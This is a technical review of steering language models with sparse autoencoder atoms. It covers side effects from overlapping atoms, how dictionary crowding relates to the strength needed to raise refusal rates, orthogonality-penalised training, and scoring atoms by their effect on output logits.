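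Steering with many atoms at once doesn't need an encoder either. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, defend models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests. They encode the activation, add a fixed vector of shifts Δ to the code, decode the result and add back the reconstruction error. The code z then cancels:

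$$x' = D(z + \Delta) + b + (x - Dz - b) = x + D\Delta.$$

The edit amounts to adding one vector, which can be computed in advance. On four models, this made the steering step 13 to 29 times faster than running the SAE, with a negligible numerical difference.

The encoder usually still has some influence, because researchers use it to decide which atom to add, and often how much. They commonly scale α by the largest coefficient the encoder has given that atom.

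### The side effect of adding an atom

Taking the dot product of the steered activation with a second atom gives

$$\langle d_j, x'\rangle = \langle d_j, x\rangle + \alpha\langle d_i, d_j\rangle.$$

Adding α units of one atom shifts the component along a second atom by α times the cosine between the two. In the detection example, legal language has a cosine of 0.3 with formal tone and −0.2 with both poetry and slang. Adding 10 units of legal language raises the component along formal tone by 3 and lowers the components along poetry and slang by 2 each.

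Whether this changes the model's behaviour depends on how later layers read the activation. If a layer reads formal tone along a direction perpendicular to the legal atom, the edit would not change that reading. A sparse solver might also attribute the whole change to legal language, since the edit only increases the legal atom's coefficient in the sum. The cosine gives the exact side effect only for a readout that uses the second atom as its weights.

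### Crowded atoms need a smaller push

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a dictionary's geometry predicts how strongly one has to steer to change a model's behaviour. They measured how often a model refused 100 prompts from a benchmark of unsafe requests. For each atom, they recorded the smallest of eight steering coefficients, ranging from 0.25 to 20, that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points.

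They ranked the dictionary's atoms by how much more often each was active on unsafe prompts than on neutral text, took the top 300, and dropped any that barely changed the model's output. This left 75 to 300 atoms per experiment. For each one they calculated the average cosine with its 50 nearest neighbours, which is the earlier crowding score with more neighbours. The table gives the rank correlation between crowding and the force an atom needed. A negative value means that more crowded atoms tended to need less force.

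| Model and layer | Atoms in dictionary | Reached the threshold | Correlation, those atoms | Correlation, all tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 16,384 | 88 of 100 | −0.288 | −0.206 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 65,536 | 89 of 100 | −0.435 | −0.394 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 16,384 | 73 of 100 | −0.512 | −0.222 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 16,384 | 54 of 100 | −0.125 | −0.149 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 16,384 | 73 of 75 | −0.546 | −0.523 |
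| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 16,384 | 54 of 100 | −0.327 | −0.258 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 131,072 | 300 of 300 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 131,072 | 300 of 300 | −0.220 | −0.220 |

The sign of the correlation is consistent, and the result for Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 is fairly strong. The cosine with the single nearest neighbour gave similar results, including −0.266 on Llama at layer 15. With the larger dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, crowding predicted cost better (a correlation of −0.435) than the change in refusals in a trial run at a coefficient of 1 (−0.339).

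The result at layer 22 is weaker than it looks, because the correlation weakens from −0.512 to −0.222 when the 27 atoms that never reached the threshold are included. If isolation makes atoms hard to steer, those 27 should mostly be isolated, and including them should strengthen the correlation. The lack of a clear correlation at layer 24 may be partly an artefact. Activations there are about 2.5 times as long, and Khan and colleagues scaled the push to match, which caused much of the steered text to break down.

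On Qwen3-8B the relationship disappeared among the 98 atoms that reached the threshold. Across all 113 atoms it was positive, at 0.275, so crowded atoms were more likely never to respond. Khan and colleagues describe this as geometry predicting whether an atom can steer at all, but the direction is the opposite of that on Gemma and Llama.

Users also can't rely on crowding to choose a coefficient. A regression on crowding, nearest-neighbour cosine and how often atoms were active together explained at most 7% of the variance in the logarithm of the coefficient an atom needed when tested on held-out atoms, and in two settings it did worse than guessing the average. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the coarse grid of coefficients, since nearly all atoms for Gemma-2-2B at layer 20 needed a coefficient of 2, 3 or 5. The grid may be part of the reason, but the rank correlations come from the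 same grid. The geometry did better at separating atoms that needed a coefficient of at most 3 from those that needed a larger one, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.82.

### Why crowding might matter

Khan and colleagues explain the result with the side-effect formula. They argue that steering a crowded atom also moves the activation along its neighbours' directions, and that the effects add up if those neighbours promote refusal too. But the dictionary isn't part of the network, so deleting every neighbour from it would not change the steered activation or the model's response.

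Crowding must therefore reflect something about the atom's own direction. Suppose refusal depends on how far the activation moves along some direction r, and crossing the threshold requires a shift of T. An edit along atom dᵢ must then have size T/⟨dᵢ, r⟩, which is 2T for an atom with a cosine of 0.5 to r and 5T for one with a cosine of 0.2. All the tested atoms were related to refusal in some way, and the crowded ones plausibly lie closer to r.

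Some of the paper's data fit this account. Khan and colleagues estimated a refusal direction by averaging the selected atoms. The neighbours of low-cost atoms had an average cosine of 0.129 with this direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of high-cost atoms. A more direct test would compare each atom's cost with its own cosine to a refusal direction found by another method.

*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports a similar result across layers of Gemma-2-9B. One atom at layer 28 steered the model strongly. The most similar atoms in neighbouring layers also steered it, though both their similarity and their effect tended to shrink with distance from layer 28. Adding the original atom at earlier layers worked about as well as adding it at layer 28. The paper concludes that the similar atoms steer the model because they contain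 the original atom's pattern.

### Training atoms for isolated edits

Khan and colleagues leave the side effects of editing for future work. Miller and colleagues try to prevent them by training atoms to overlap as little as possible, so that editing one feature does not change the others.

Their theorem assumes that the network reads the code by taking dot products with the atoms. After an edit adds δ to coefficient j, those readings differ from the true code by

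$$(D^\top D - I)(z + \delta e_j),$$

where eⱼ is a vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. The part that involves δ is the side-effect formula for all the other atoms at once, and its squared length is δ² times the sum of their squared cosines with atom j. The average squared error in the model's output probabilities, over all choices of j, is then at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|A\|^2\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\,\|(D^\top D - I)z\|^2 + \delta^2 (n-1)\,\bar\mu\Bigr).$$

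Here A is the matrix that turns a code into scores for possible outputs, ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and μ̄ is the mean squared coherence. The first term is the interference present before any edit, and the second is the interference the edit adds.

The second term can't be close to zero for an overcomplete dictionary. By the Welch bound, (n − 1)μ̄ is at least n/d − 1, which is 27.4 for the paper's 65,536 atoms in 2,304 dimensions. Averaged over the atoms, the squared shifts in the other readings therefore add up to at least 27 times the intended squared shift. For random directions the figure is 28.4. Training can remove overlap above the random level, but after that it can do little except spread the remaining interference thinly.

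In the main experiment, Miller and colleagues fine-tuned an existing SAE for Gemma-2-2B on mathematics problems with a penalty on squared cosines, using 1,024 random atoms at each step. They then froze the dictionary, inserted the SAE after layer 13 so that all information passed through it, and fine-tuned the model around it. They did this with three penalty strengths and with no penalty.

To test the edits, they found 12 atoms for male first names. They took 30 word problems about male characters from an existing benchmark and replaced the original name in each with one of the 12. Whenever that name's atom was active, they set its coefficient to zero and inserted a different name's atom with a coefficient of 200. Trying every swap on every problem gave 3,960 cases. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. The old name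 almost never appeared, and mathematical accuracy was about the same.

In another example, replacing "Mike" with an atom for words beginning with "aqua" made the model write about Aquaman, and it still correctly calculated that he writes 624 pages a year.

However, Miller and colleagues point out that correct arithmetic is only a modest test of isolation, because the answer doesn't depend on the name. They also measured two kinds of side effect, using the share of the original answer's tokens that survive in the same order (higher is better) and how much the mix of active atoms changes (lower is better).

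| Swapped concept | Wording kept, no penalty | Wording kept, strongest penalty | Change in atoms, no penalty | Change in atoms, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 0.763 | 0.773 | 0.222 | 0.214 |
| Animals | 0.761 | 0.819 | 0.259 | 0.246 |
| Locations | 0.898 | 0.894 | 0.236 | 0.182 |

The confidence intervals are clearly separate in three of the six comparisons: the change in atoms for names and for locations, and the wording for animals. For names, the two weaker penalties did worse than no penalty on both measures, although their atoms overlapped less. This doesn't fit well with a simple rule that less overlap means fewer side effects.

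A smaller experiment on Llama-3.2-1B supports the main result. The new name appeared more often as the penalty increased, and the two strongest penalties also removed the old name more reliably.

The improvement could have other causes. With the strongest penalty, the Gemma SAE used only about two-thirds as many atoms as it did with no penalty, so fewer features were available to interfere. Each version of the model was also fine-tuned around its own dictionary and may have learned to rely on those atoms. An SAE trained to describe a fixed model doesn't have this advantage. OrtSAE's small gain on SCR, by contrast, came without any change to the model.

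### Cheap edits and isolated edits

The two papers seem to recommend opposite kinds of atom. Crowded atoms need a smaller push, while atoms with little overlap should disturb other features less. An edit's side effect depends on both the size of the push (the coefficient) and the overlap (the cosine), so the comparison changes when both edits have to achieve the same result.

Suppose a crowded atom has neighbours at a cosine of 0.3 and needs a steering coefficient of 2 to reach the refusal threshold, while an isolated atom has neighbours at 0.15 and needs a coefficient of 5. With the same coefficient, the crowded atom moves its neighbours twice as far. But when each atom gets only the coefficient it needs, the crowded one moves its neighbours by 0.6 and the isolated one by 0.75.

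These numbers are plausible for Gemma-2-2B at layer 20, where crowding scores averaged 0.194 (standard deviation 0.053) and costs ranged from 2 to 10. Costs varied more than crowding, so an atom's cost may affect its side effects more than its neighbours do. Khan and colleagues propose measuring side effects both at each atom's own cost and at a shared coefficient of 1.

A shift along a neighbouring atom is sometimes wanted. If someone wants more refusals and the neighbouring atoms represent different reasons for refusing, moving all of them is part of the intended effect. The same shift would be a problem for someone trying to change only one of those reasons.

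*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tests more directly whether side effects are predictable. It measures how consistent an atom's effect is across contexts and how widely the edit changes other features. Easily computed feature statistics predicted both to some extent before any steering. However, the predictive statistics differed between models and dictionaries, so a rule learned from one SAE may not apply to another.

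### Removing features from Pythia-160M

The restricted-isometry experiments of Nelson and colleagues allow a comparison of R_S with SCR and TPP, the benchmarks that remove features. R_S is lower when the atoms that an encoder ranks highly together overlap less.

| SAE type | R_S | SCR | TPP | Sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.183 | 0.381 | 0.043 | 0.909 |
| AbsTopK | 0.183 | 0.330 | 0.031 | 0.906 |
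| AbsTopK, regularised | 0.114 | 0.348 | 0.043 | 0.907 |
| Regularised, five-step encoder | 0.132 | 0.293 | 0.044 | 0.908 |

The second and third rows are the closest comparison, because those SAEs differ only in the penalty on R_S. The penalty lowered R_S and raised both SCR and TPP, even though reconstruction was slightly worse. Nelson and colleagues cautiously suggest that better conditioning may be related to usefulness.

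The other rows don't support a general rule. TopK has the same R_S as AbsTopK but the best SCR score. The SAE with the five-step encoder has a much lower R_S than either but the worst SCR score. Nelson and colleagues think SCR may favour TopK because a coefficient of zero clearly means "absent" there, whereas in AbsTopK zero lies between positive and negative values. If so, TopK's advantage over AbsTopK would come from the code rather than the atoms.

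The penalty's gains, 0.018 for SCR and 0.012 for TPP, are also well below the gaps that Chanin found necessary to compare single runs reliably on Gemma-2-2B. The required gaps may differ on Pythia-160M, but four SAE types would still be too few to establish a relationship. Sparse probing, which doesn't use the atoms, varied by only 0.003.

SCR can also depend on how well the encoder and the dictionary fit together, which no measure of the atoms alone can show. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) examine the dot product between each atom and its own row of encoder weights. In ordinary SAEs, many of these products are near 1, but a substantial share are near 0. Their method forces every product to equal 1, so adding one unit of an atom raises that atom's encoder sum by exactly one.

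On Pythia-160M, the new method improved SCR at every sparsity level tested. On Gemma-2-2B, standard training was slightly better up to about 110 active atoms, and the new method was better beyond that. The method also changed the atoms, which became more similar across training runs, so the gain in SCR may not come from the encoder alone.

### Reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability scores

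The usual scores for SAEs also don't reliably predict how well an SAE will work for editing. In the experiments of Nelson and colleagues, the SAE with the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the four but the worst SCR score.

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, covering five SAE types and six levels of sparsity, and gave each SAE an interpretability score from automated labelling. To measure steering, they took 100 labelled atoms from each SAE and added them while the model followed ordinary instructions. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any rating gave zero overall.

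The two scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, so in a random pair of the SAEs, the one with better labels also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 with about 50 active atoms, and had disappeared by 520.

The choice of atoms within a dictionary made a bigger difference. Wang and colleagues amplified each feature and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Keeping only the features with large changes raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues tried several subsets for each SAE and kept the one that steered best. Still, an average over a whole dictionary would not show such a large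 difference between its atoms.

Wang and colleagues also report that the link with interpretability disappears after this selection, with a correlation of −0.069. But they correlated interpretability with the percentage improvement in steering, not with the final steering score. An SAE that already steered well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the result doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the selected atoms.

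Sparsity and reconstruction help in some comparisons. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compares two autoencoders that differ only in their penalty. One penalises the sum of absolute coefficients, which produces sparse codes, and the other penalises their squares, which doesn't. Both steered a representation towards a target class about equally well, but the sparse one moved it less relative to the other classes. This held for all three models and all three target classes tested. The result suggests that a sparse code helps, but it doesn't show that the sparser of two SAEs will steer better.

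*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers the image representations of the vision model CLIP to improve classification, and uses reconstruction error to decide when not to steer. A general-purpose SAE reconstructed some kinds of image badly, including aircraft, and steering those images could make classification substantially worse. Leaving the activation unchanged whenever the reconstruction was poor avoided most of the harm and kept most of the gains on other images. A high error can therefore be a sign that a dictionary doesn't suit the data. This result doesn't establish that small differences in error predict which of two suitable dictionaries steers better.

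### Measuring what an atom does to the output

Instead of comparing atoms with each other, one can compare them with directions that the network itself uses. A language model's last step multiplies the final activation by an unembedding matrix, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The resulting dot products, called logits, determine how likely each token is to come next. Leaving aside the later layers and the model's final normalisation, adding α times an atom changes the logit of token t by

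$$\alpha \langle u_t, d_i\rangle,$$

where u_t is the token's unembedding vector. This has the same form as the side-effect formula, with a vector the network is known to read in place of a second atom.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculate these products for every token after applying the final normalisation to the atom. The calculation uses only the atom and the model's weights, so it needs no encoder or text. It is unrelated to spark, coherence or restricted isometry. For one atom at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, the highest-scoring tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

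They then use three tests to check whether an atom's top tokens belong together. The top ten tokens should have similar spellings, their embeddings should point in similar directions, and the scores of the top hundred should be concentrated on a few tokens. The cutoff for each test is the median value at the layer two-thirds of the way through the model. On average across layers, about a quarter of the atoms passed all three tests in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none passed in the first layers and more than half did in the last.

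To check that these scores reflect real effects, Liu and Deng removed passing atoms on inputs where those atoms were strongly active. They compared each removal with that of a failing atom of similar size, active at the same position. Removing the passing atom changed the relevant logit more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for passing atoms and 0.02 to 0.13 for failing ones. Because this check removes atoms, it relies on the encoder's coefficients, although the scores don't.

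The scores cover only an atom's direct effect on the output. An atom in an early layer may work mainly by changing what later layers compute, so Liu and Deng also calculate how each atom affects the next layer's attention, which controls what information moves between tokens. The spelling test excludes some atoms that could be useful for steering. For example, an atom that makes refusals more likely might promote "cannot", "sorry" and "unable", which have related uses but dissimilar spellings.
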